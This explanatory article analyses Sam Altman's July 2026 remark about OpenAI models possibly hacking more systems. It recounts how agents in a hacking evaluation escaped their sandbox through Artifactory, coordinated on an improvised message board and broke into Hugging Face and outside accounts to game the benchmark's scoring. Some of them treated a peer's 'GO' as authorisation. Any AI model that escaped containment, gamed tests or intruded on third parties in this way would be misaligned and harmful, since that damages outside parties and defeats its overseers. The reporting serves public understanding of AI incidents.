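# Sam Altman's July 2026 remark that OpenAI's models could have hacked more companies

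## The break-in at Hugging Face that led to the question

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. On 29 July, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether OpenAI could have hacked other systems too, and Altman replied that there could be others. The significance of his reply depends on what the models did at Hugging Face and why. Evidence on both comes from the two companies' accounts and a review by outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to read the models' records.

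### The companies, the agents and the test

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Hugging Face, founded in New York in 2016 by three French entrepreneurs, runs a website where developers publish AI models for others to download, along with datasets for training and testing them. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. More than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run AI. Those numbers explain some of the alarm in July. Companies often run the models they download on their own machines, so an intruder who could alter the models on Hugging Face might gain deep access to those companies' systems.

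The intruders were agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line or a browser, so that they can act over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent fixing a bug, for instance, will read the code, try a change, run it, read the error message and try something else, and may continue for hours.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which test what the model can do, including how well it can hack. OpenAI runs them to learn a model's abilities before deciding what limits to put on it. It ran its hacking evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from the internet and other systems.

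A model in such a test also runs with fewer restraints than the one a customer uses. OpenAI gives the customer's model three production safeguards: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions before the first takes them. OpenAI leaves the filters off in hacking evaluations because testers learn little about whether a model could succeed if it refuses to try. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August technical report that the models in the Hugging Face incident had been running without any of the three safeguards.

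The evaluation was *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which has 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers) and the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Academics in the United States and Germany designed the test, and co-authors at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave feedback and helped with access to their models. In each task, the agent gets a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn them into an attack that gains forbidden access. To prove the attack worked, the agent must retrieve a flag, a secret value that the test generates afresh and stores where only a working attack should be able to reach it. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt, and the first agent passes only if this reviewer judges that it used the assigned flaw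 rather than a shortcut.

The tasks are hard. With two hours for each, the best model that Wang and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. They ran these experiments with the models' safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was following ordinary practice when it did the same. Some of the tasks may have no solution, since OpenAI found after the break-in that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them.

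### From 8 July to 21 July

OpenAI set its agents to work on ExploitGym in the second week of July, although staff had seen warning signs in its research systems since late May. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. From 8 July, agents got past that isolation and reached the public internet. They also found a way to leave messages for one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, after six days of work inside OpenAI. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, roughly 1,200 joined a message board that agents had improvised, and they posted more than 70,000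 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 production workers, which are servers that process datasets for the site. They took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster (a group of machines working as one system) and a foothold in a second, and downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code. They collected passwords, tokens and keys that gave access to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code store and staff messaging platform. The agents went from a single worker to administrative access in under 13 hours, on a weekend.

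The agents took little customer material relative to that access. In late July Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related hacking test. The agents also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no harm to other customers' models or datasets. A company has reason to play down the damage after a break-in, but OpenAI's account also describes the private data as limited and focuses on the same kind of test files.

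The two companies' dates appear to conflict because Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems. Hugging Face had recovered records of what the agents did beforehand on a third party's machine. The agents also used a few accounts and services outside both companies. Hugging Face wrote throughout of "the agent" because hundreds of separate test runs, passing tools and stolen credentials to each other, looked to it like one intruder.

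When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know who was behind the break-in. The disclosure said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack "end to end", that the company had reported it to law enforcement, and that users should replace their access tokens as a precaution. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. It said the model could have been a commercial one that someone had tricked out of its restrictions, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Either would have meant a human attacker using an AI tool. That was a reasonable assumption, since people in earlier attacks had used AI to write code or phishing emails or to automate single tasks, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) pointed out. However, after OpenAI came forward, Fatimah's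 *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had suspected a frontier lab, one of the few developers of the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later a security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Agents in the same hacking evaluation were by then attacking OpenAI itself, and its staff began shutting the evaluation down. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

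The companies made the connection on 20 July through Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's staff found among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while cleaning up after its break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. This is about as firm as such an identification gets, since two separate inquiries had found the same credentials and the same account before their staff compared notes.

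OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day, 21 July, and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". Altman posted a shorter statement on social media about a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, though it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police report.

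In its announcement, OpenAI referred to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". This wording suggested that the second model would be released to customers, but OpenAI corrected it on 28 July, saying that the model was an internal-only research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the August technical report, the prototype is comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. OpenAI had trained it, among other things, to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents, and both behaviours are easy to see in the events of July.

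The research model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the review team, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary with the same title as the full review. Even so, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public earlier that month, so one of the two intruding models was also available to customers, though with safeguards in place.

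### What the agents were after

OpenAI had asked each of these agents to hack a target inside the test, and Hugging Face was not one of the targets. The agents worked out for themselves that Hugging Face might host material connected with ExploitGym, and went looking for it to cheat. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as its designers intended. Most cases are mundane, such as looking up an answer on a public website.

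Both companies first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, which now looks only partly right. METR found that the agents on the message board needed only hours to work out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They didn't simply hand the flags in because they had read the ExploitGym paper, knew that the published test also checks how an agent got its flag, and expected to fail that check. They tried to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary, this is the most common reason that agents gave in their written reasoning for joining in. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

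One reason to prefer this version is that the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the agents' actions alone. However, the reviewers say there was so much material that they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their finding also agrees with the account OpenAI published the same day, but this is weaker support than it seems because OpenAI had drawn on their work. For most purposes, the difference between the two versions is slight. In both, the agents were trying to pass a test, which fits their almost complete lack of interest in customers' data.

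The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's plain-language account dated 26 August, reports that the company's version of the test never included the second check. The flags the agents already had would have passed, but many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around the nonexistent check.

The unsolvable tasks seem to have led to the break-in. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. An agent with a solvable task could just work on it, but an agent with an impossible task, a great deal of computing time and training that discouraged giving up tried approaches further and further removed from the task itself.

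Some of the agents' reasoning shows that they understood the limits of the assignment. Before running code on Hugging Face's systems, one wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", and held off. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, one calling the activity "clearly unethical". No person asked for the attack on Hugging Face, though agents asked each other to carry it out.

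It also means that OpenAI had to search the records of what its agents did to find out where they had been, because its instructions to them would not show this. It was still searching when the reporter stopped Altman on 29 July.

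## What Altman said and what the words assert

Altman had come to Washington mainly to talk about a new product. Semafor reported beforehand that OpenAI wanted to brief policymakers on its latest model while the Trump administration finished a voluntary process for reviewing such models, due on 1 August. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang are heading to Capitol Hill* (Tolomia, 2026) listed lawmakers' concerns about cybersecurity among the planned topics, along with the effect of AI agents on workers' productivity.

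On Wednesday 29 July Altman met senators in private. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) names Bernie Moreno, Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock. Altman said he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with them, though it was not the focus of the meetings.

### The exchange

The fullest account is Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, published the next morning in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. A reporter asked Altman, "Could there be other systems that were hacked by OpenAI?" He answered, "I mean there could be, yeah." The next question was whether OpenAI was looking into those systems. Altman said "Thank you" and moved on.

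The answer is well documented. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to “pace” AI development*, quoted the same words in Fortune on 30 July, and the Chinese outlet Reference News published the question and a translation of the answer that day. Neither mentions the follow-up, so the "Thank you" depends on Kanchwala's article. Directly after the exchange, that article links to a post by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which may be the source of the wording. RT alone would be a poor source for a remark that embarrasses an American executive, but because Fortune quotes the same answer, it is unlikely that anyone invented the rest of the exchange.

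Altman's "Thank you" does not show that OpenAI had failed to look, since people say it to end a conversation in a corridor. He could truthfully have said yes. OpenAI answered the question in an update to its incident page dated the same day. The update said that the company had been working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response. Part of their job was to check OpenAI's understanding of the "impact to other third parties".

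A reporter also asked Altman whether he planned to discuss slowing down AI with the administration. "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", he said. He preferred to speak of a need to "pace" the technology as models grow more capable, which he thought was "in everyone's interest". According to Nolan, he also said he agreed with many of the principles in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published the day before. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) adds that Altman told reporters OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the letter.

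Altman was careful about what he endorsed that day. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg and Politico, says he was "certainly" in favour of legislation on AI and cybersecurity. He did not commit to mandatory vetting of the most advanced models. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) summarised his position as support for legislation "to slow AI development", which is close to the description he had declined to accept.

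### How much "there could be" asserts

"Could" can describe an ability or a possibility that the speaker can't rule out. The reporter asked about systems that "were hacked", in the past tense, so Altman was agreeing that, for all he knew, OpenAI's agents had already broken into at least one more system. If the reporter had asked whether OpenAI's models could hack other systems, Altman's yes would have been about their skill, which few people doubted after Hugging Face.

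That is a very weak claim. "There could be" is true if, given everything Altman knew, the probability that at least one such system existed was above zero, so it fits a 1% chance as well as a 99% chance. It also doesn't specify how many systems there might be or how badly the agents had compromised them. The sentence would be true if there were one account with a leaked password or fifty companies with intruders on their main servers.

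I think Altman's "could" is weak evidence of how likely he thought further break-ins were. Listeners often take the word to mean "possible but not likely", because they expect people to use the strongest word they honestly can. Someone who was 99% sure and said only "could" would be misleading them. But the reporter had used the word first and Altman merely repeated it, and the head of a company under investigation has reason to prefer a noncommittal word whatever he privately believes.

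Altman could not honestly have answered "no" before OpenAI finished its review, which was still under way. He might well have given the same reply whether investigators had found nothing further or a dozen promising leads. If the reply was about equally likely in both cases, it should barely change anyone's estimate of which was true. At most, it suggested that the review was unfinished, which OpenAI had already said publicly.

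### Warning, admission or conceded possibility

Journalists described these few words differently. Kanchwala called them "a candid admission". Reference News wrote that Altman did not rule out the possibility. Two days after the exchange, IBTimes UK published *Sam Altman Warns More Companies Could Have Been Hacked by OpenAI* (2026) and wrote in the subheading that Altman "hinted" at it.

To warn people is to tell them about a danger so that they can act on it. Hugging Face did this in its disclosure of 16 July, when it told users to replace their access tokens. Altman did not raise the subject himself on 29 July. He named no service that might be affected and suggested no precaution, so a security manager who heard him would not have known which records to check.

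There is still a case for "warns", the verb IBTimes UK used. Altman was answering a question, but an answer can be a warning, as when a doctor confirms to a patient who asks that a drug can damage the liver. He had also volunteered his alarm that week. Nolan reports that in a podcast interview published on the Tuesday, Altman said the Hugging Face hack was the first security event he had felt viscerally and that he was surprised more people did not feel the same way. "Warns" fits the podcast better than the exchange on Capitol Hill.

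An admission is different because it need not help anyone. The speaker accepts that something is true, usually something that counts against him. Reference News reported an admission when it wrote that Altman acknowledged OpenAI had made mistakes. On whether other systems were hacked, he admitted at most that OpenAI could not rule it out. This matters because a company that cannot say where its own agents have been has a serious problem. Kanchwala can fairly call that an "admission", but the word is wrong if readers take it to mean that Altman confirmed more victims.

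When asked whether something might have happened, Altman conceded the possibility by declining to deny it. Of the four wordings, Reference News's is the closest to what he said, although the translation loses the offhand tone of "I mean" and "yeah". "Hinted" is the furthest away, because people who hint at something generally know more than they are saying. Altman may have known more, since he had access to the company's investigators and ended the conversation when the reporter pressed him, but he could have behaved the same way if he knew nothing further.

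### From "systems" to "companies"

The IBTimes UK headline also changed the reporter's word "systems" to "companies". A system can be a server, a cluster of machines or one customer's account on a larger service, and one company may run thousands. Agents could therefore have hacked more systems without hacking more companies, for instance by entering further machines at Hugging Face. They could also have entered a customer's account without entering the hosting company's own systems. Nolan reports that this had already happened at Modal Labs, which rents out computing infrastructure, where a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet.

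A reader of the headline would picture more cases like Hugging Face, but Altman did not say anything that specific. In the headline's defence, "other systems" in ordinary conversation probably means systems belonging to someone else, and most of those would belong to companies.

The claims about business are harder to trace to Altman. IBTimes UK's summary of the article says he warned of cybersecurity risks "as AI becomes integral to business operations" and emphasised responsible deployment. The article opens by saying that AI is "becoming deeply embedded in corporate operations worldwide". A photo caption adds that Altman highlighted the need for advanced cybersecurity as AI becomes vital to critical infrastructure, but the photo is a screenshot from a TED video and does not show him on Capitol Hill.

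All of these statements are in the outlet's voice, without quotation marks. Kanchwala, Nolan and PYMNTS quote nothing from Altman that day about the risks to businesses that adopt AI. The closest item is the planned discussion of agents and productivity, which is about what businesses could gain. Those risks are also a different subject from the one the reporter raised. The attack on Hugging Face was not a result of the company building an OpenAI model into its operations, and the "other systems" could have included those of a company that used no AI.

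The second half of the headline, on pacing being "in everyone's interest", does use Altman's words accurately, but it joins them to a remark he made in reply to a separate question. The connection still has a basis in what he said. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Altman said on the podcast that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and then that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

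### Was the answer candid?

That depends a good deal on what the reporter meant by "other". If it meant "other than Hugging Face", OpenAI had answered the question the day before. It disclosed in its July 28 update that its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote in a July 31 letter that the models had "compromised accounts on other third-party platforms". On this reading, "there could be" understated the truth, and Altman should have said yes and added that OpenAI had already published some of the cases.

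The reporter may instead have meant systems beyond those OpenAI had already disclosed. Nolan read the exchange this way, listing the four services and then quoting Altman as a sign that "the scope may not even stop there". This reading is natural because the press had been reporting on a second victim since Tuesday. Nobody at OpenAI could have given a firm answer to that question, so "there could be" was about right.

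The case for calling Altman candid is strongest here. In its update, OpenAI had reported finding nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. This carefully described what the company had found so far, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that there was nothing else to find. Altman could have given reporters the same reassurance, but he plainly accepted that there might be more. The update was also not a high standard of openness. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted its seven bullet points with the 23 pages that Hugging Face had published.

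However, Altman left out everything OpenAI did know, so someone who saw only a clip of the exchange would not have learned that there were four other services, that OpenAI was notifying their owners, or that a review was in progress. His answer on this awkward subject was vaguer than the company's page, but he was more definite about a reassuring fact on the same trip. OpenAI had written that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research prototype involved in the attack, and Altman, as Nolan points out, went further and told people in Washington that the model had been "permanently deactivated".

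This second case is the better one for known intrusions. Altman was a little franker than the page about intrusions OpenAI might not have found, but anyone who had read the update already knew the search was continuing. He could still defend the word "could" by saying that an agent has not hacked anything if it logs in to an account with a password someone left in public view.

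## What counts as a company being hacked by a model

That defence depends on what "hacked" means, and journalists were already using the word loosely. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* described the use of the four accounts in OpenAI's July 28 update as break-ins at the services. The news agency AFP went further, writing in a story published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) that the agent had "attempted to breach four other companies". OpenAI had reported the use of one account at each company, but no attacks on the companies' own systems.

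According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023), US federal law has no single definition of cybercrime, and the main statute against it does not contain the word "hack". It is easier to first work out what the agents did in each place, and then decide which of those actions count as hacking.

### A scale of access

OpenAI distinguished three situations in the update: using public web tools without compromising anything, account-level access, and platform-level compromise. The table adds two more that are needed to cover the events of July, and orders all five by how much control the agent gains over something that belongs to someone else.

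| Kind of access | Definition | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a public service | The agent does what the service offers everyone, in the way its owner intended | Opening a public page that lists bugs in an open-source project |
| Unwanted use of an open service | Anyone may use the service, but the agent uses it in a way its owner would refuse | Passing stolen data through a website that takes screenshots |
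| Account-level access with an exposed credential | The agent enters one user's account with a password, token or key that it found in public view | Keeping files in a stranger's account at "Organization 1" |
| Running code in a customer's rented environment | The agent runs its own commands in computing space that a customer rents, without controlling the host | Taking over a customer's application hosted on Modal |
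| Platform-level compromise | The agent controls part of the systems that run the service itself | The Hugging Face intrusion |

The screenshot case shows that an agent can do a lot through a service without breaking into it. An agent holding a stolen Hugging Face credential wrote a very long web address that contained a whole web page, and asked a public screenshot service to capture it. When the service's browser opened the page, a script in it fetched data from Hugging Face and displayed it on the page. The service returned the screenshot, and the agent read the data from it. The service's owner would surely have objected, but the agent had used only what the service offers everyone. OpenAI's view was that cases like this involved no compromise of an account or a platform, which seems right for the screenshot service, though the agent did take data from Hugging Face.

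American case law supports the same conclusion, at least for ordinary use. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, in which a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". That covers an agent reading a public bug page, but applies less clearly to the screenshot trick, where the agent got someone else's browser to run its script.

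The scale measures control, which is different from harm. An agent that reads one account full of medical records may hurt more people than an agent that takes over a server holding public data. One kind of access can also lead to another. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Agents used exposed tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get from users' accounts to the production servers.

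A full list of the companies that OpenAI's models hacked in July would include OpenAI but not JFrog. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 stored secrets, which amounts to a platform-level compromise. JFrog makes Artifactory, the package-storage software whose flaws let the agents out of the sandbox, but the agents attacked a copy that OpenAI ran itself, so they never entered JFrog's systems.

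### The outside accounts

OpenAI gave few details of the four accounts in its July 28 update. The models used one to relay traffic and prepare material, and another to store data. They only read the other two, which played no part in compromising Hugging Face. OpenAI gave no number or date for the "few accounts" from other evaluations. It had seen no sign of wider effects on the services or on their other users.

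OpenAI did not name the services or say who held the accounts. Each account holder could have been a company, a student or a research group, so AFP's "four other companies" can at most refer to the owners of the services.

In its August technical report, OpenAI described two of the outside parties in more detail. The first, which it calls Organization 1, runs a platform where developers store software packages and container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run). At 18:14 UTC on 9 July, agents found a credential for one user's account in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Forty-five minutes later they uploaded their first image. Until 13 July they used the account to store attack code, stolen credentials and data they had collected from other services. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of this account. Because Organization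 1 is anonymous, outsiders can't check this finding with it.

The other party was a customer of Modal. On the day Altman spoke, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who linked the customer's application to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. OpenAI confirmed the link in August.

These two are probably the storage account and the relay in the July 28 update. OpenAI has not said so, and the Modal case fits poorly, because the update was about exposed credentials and Modal's customer required no login. A possible explanation is that, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents shared a CyberGym key on their message board before they first ran code in the application. If OpenAI counted the application as an account for that reason, the agents used four outside services in this way during the Hugging Face attack, and if not, they used five.

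The August report also describes earlier cases of account-level access. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents used exposed tokens to create a repository and to set up a small program on the site that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI found no link between this activity and the July break-in. It has not said whether the "few accounts" in the update include these users' accounts.

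### Is a service hacked when one user's password leaks?

One argument against counting this as a hack is that the agents did not defeat any protection. The service required a valid credential, and the agents supplied one, so its security worked as designed. The credential was publicly visible, so the agents did not have to steal it.

This argument holds for the service but not for the account. Suppose a hotel guest drops a key card in the street and a stranger uses it to sleep in the guest's room. The hotel's locks work, and the stranger hasn't broken into its office or taken over its booking system. But he has entered a room without permission, because losing a key is different from inviting people in. Similarly, agents that logged in to an account at Organization 1 intruded on the account's holder without compromising the platform.

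Courts have recognised that a website, like the hotel, can refuse access that a user has allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where users had willingly given Power Ventures their Facebook credentials. The appeals court held that Facebook could still refuse the company access, and that continuing after Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. If a platform can overrule a user who shares a password on purpose, an accidental leak looks like even weaker permission. The comparison is limited because nobody suggests that the four services had told OpenAI to stay out beforehand. But unlike Power Ventures, the agents did not have the account holders' permission.

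So "an agent hacked an account on a service" is accurate, but "an agent hacked the service" is wrong if listeners take it to mean the operator lost control of its systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Who is the victim when the host is intact?

Modal runs each customer's programs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal says that neither its platform nor the isolation between customers was compromised "in any way". It adds that the customer had designed the open application to compile and run code from anyone.

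Modal has a commercial interest in this version, but Hugging Face and OpenAI both support it. Hugging Face, which had no reason to protect Modal, described a public code-testing sandbox hosted on a third party's infrastructure in its timeline (quoted by Willison, 28 July). OpenAI also concluded that entering the application had not compromised the underlying platform. Press reports were less careful, with Axios describing the incident as the agents' hack of a second company and Fortune (2026) calling Modal "the second company affected" while reporting that Modal's own systems had not been breached.

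The customer is the better candidate for a victim, because the agents did more than run code in the application. That alone would arguably not be a hack, since the application was roughly meant for running strangers' code. An agent first ran code there at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. By 11:34, agents could run commands as root, the user with full control of the container, though only one command per submission. By 20:16, two agents had an interactive root shell, which let them give commands continuously and send traffic out through the container. They kept the container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, and on 12 July they connected it to Hugging Face's private network.

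At 08:30 this was at worst unwanted use of an open service. By the evening the agents had taken over the customer's environment and were running it for their own purposes, which most security staff would call a compromise. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* attributes the exposure to the customer's configuration, not to Modal's infrastructure. That configuration made it easy for the agents to get in, but it did not make the takeover permitted use.

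"Second company hacked" is a poor description of what happened, because the company, Modal, kept control of its platform. The party that lost control was a Modal customer that was running a benchmark project's application and may not have been a company.

### Does read-only access count?

Two of the four visits were called read-only, but an intruder can do harm just by reading. Security staff generally judge an intrusion by whether it affected the confidentiality of information, its integrity (whether anyone altered it) or its availability to the people who need it. Unauthorized reading doesn't affect integrity or availability, but it does breach confidentiality, as when a thief copies a customer database without changing anything.

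The phrase also describes only what the models did, though the credentials may have allowed them to change or delete things. How serious the two visits were depends mostly on what was in the accounts, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The accounts could have contained private correspondence, or only settings and test files.

Read-only access therefore belongs with account-level access on the scale. It is less alarming than the relay and storage cases in one respect, because the models did not use these accounts to attack anyone else.

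### The test in US law

Prosecutors would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, so nearly every server on the internet qualifies. Read-only access can be an offence. The statute defines "damage" separately, as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, which merely reading a file does not cause.

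The Supreme Court explained the first part of the test in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a folder or database. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes the case's approach to authorisation as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a court looks at whether the system was open or closed to the person. The gate is up for a public web page and down for a page behind a password. An agent can get in with a leaked password, but the leak doesn't open the page to everyone. The Modal customer's application is harder to classify because it was open to anyone who wanted to submit code, but probably not to someone who wanted to take over the container.

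The Hugging Face incident easily meets these parts of the test. Three days after OpenAI came forward, Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* concluded that the agents had entered protected computers, plainly without authorisation, and had obtained information. The remaining difficulty was identifying who had the intent.

The law may not count the agents as the hackers, even though they searched for Hugging Face and chose to attack it, as their written reasoning records. The offence applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. A week after Altman's remark, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that word in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon had sued Perplexity over a browser with a built-in AI agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Stockopedia reported that one judge asked at the June hearing, "Does an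 AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided the general question but held that this agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the person who accessed Amazon was the user who had sent the agent there.

OpenAI's staff had meant its agents to stay offline and attack only targets inside the test. Nobody sent the agents to Hugging Face, and the staff's plan makes it unlikely that OpenAI intended them to enter another company's servers.

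The Perplexity decision helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. Perplexity won because the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website. OpenAI ran its agents on its own machines for its own purposes, with no separate user involved, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. A prosecutor could therefore show access by OpenAI more easily than Amazon could show access by Perplexity, but would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended it.

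*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests a way around this. Another part of the statute covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage", and the paper argues that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could amount to disregarding a known risk. There is some evidence that the risk was known. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo pointed out that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the published ExploitGym experiments but received credit for only 120, because it had got the other 90 through flaws it was not assigned. That falls well short of attacking an outside company, but a team inside OpenAI had seen something closer to what happened in late May, when an agent reached the internet without permission. Above the Law, however, compares the evaluation to a crash test with the brakes removed, which is normal practice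 and not obviously reckless.

The larger problem with the recklessness theory is the wording of the statute, which makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, so the prosecutor still has to find a person who meant to enter Hugging Face.

Intent also separates this case from the Morris worm, which Schneier on Security compared it to when asking why OpenAI faced no charges. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through university, government and military computers, and a court upheld his conviction although he had not directed the program after its release. Morris did not intend the damage, but he wrote the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI intended neither the intrusion nor the damage.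 Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

Intent matters for punishing someone, but it is a bad test of whether a company was hacked. If "hacked by OpenAI" meant a proven crime under the CFAA, the answer to the reporter might be that OpenAI had hacked nobody, including Hugging Face. No one was using the word that way in July. A stranger who enters the wrong house by mistake is still an intruder. The reporter was asking what had happened to other people's systems, which can be judged by the scale of access without deciding who is to blame.

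### The answer on 29 July

Under a narrow definition, a company has been hacked when an intruder controls part of the systems that run its service. By the time Altman spoke, Hugging Face was the only company outside OpenAI publicly known to meet that definition. The review was unfinished, so he was correct to say "there could be" more.

Under a broad definition, a company counts as hacked if an agent entered someone's account or rented environment without permission. The answer was then yes, because the intrusions into the four accounts and the Modal customer's application, all already publicly known, meet that test. The agents' use of public web tools doesn't count even under this definition, because it didn't require entering anything closed.

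The broad yes applies to "systems", the word the reporter used. The IBTimes UK headline said "companies", and whether the yes applies to those depends on whether entering a customer's account counts as hacking the business that hosts it. If it does, at least four more organisations had been hacked. If only the account holder counts, nobody outside OpenAI and the services it had notified could say on 29 July whether any of the victims was a company.

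## Why OpenAI could not say which systems its models had reached

OpenAI could not have named every affected system on 29 July. To do that, a developer has to notice unusual activity (detection), establish that one of its own models caused it (attribution), and follow that model's records to every outside system it touched (tracing). A company can manage one of these without the others. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems within days but could not tell whose model was behind it. OpenAI knew in June which of its evaluations was causing trouble on its network, but did not find out which other systems its agents had reached.

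### Nearly eight weeks of warning signs

The problem involved Artifactory, the package-storage software that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install programs without going online. Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading those programs, so an agent that could make it fetch some other address had a way out of the sandbox. Security staff call this technique server-side request forgery.

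Agents tried to reach the internet through Artifactory in ordinary training tasks before they tried it in hacking tests. On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that linked to files on Google Drive, which it could not open offline. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had got forged requests to work and were on the internet.

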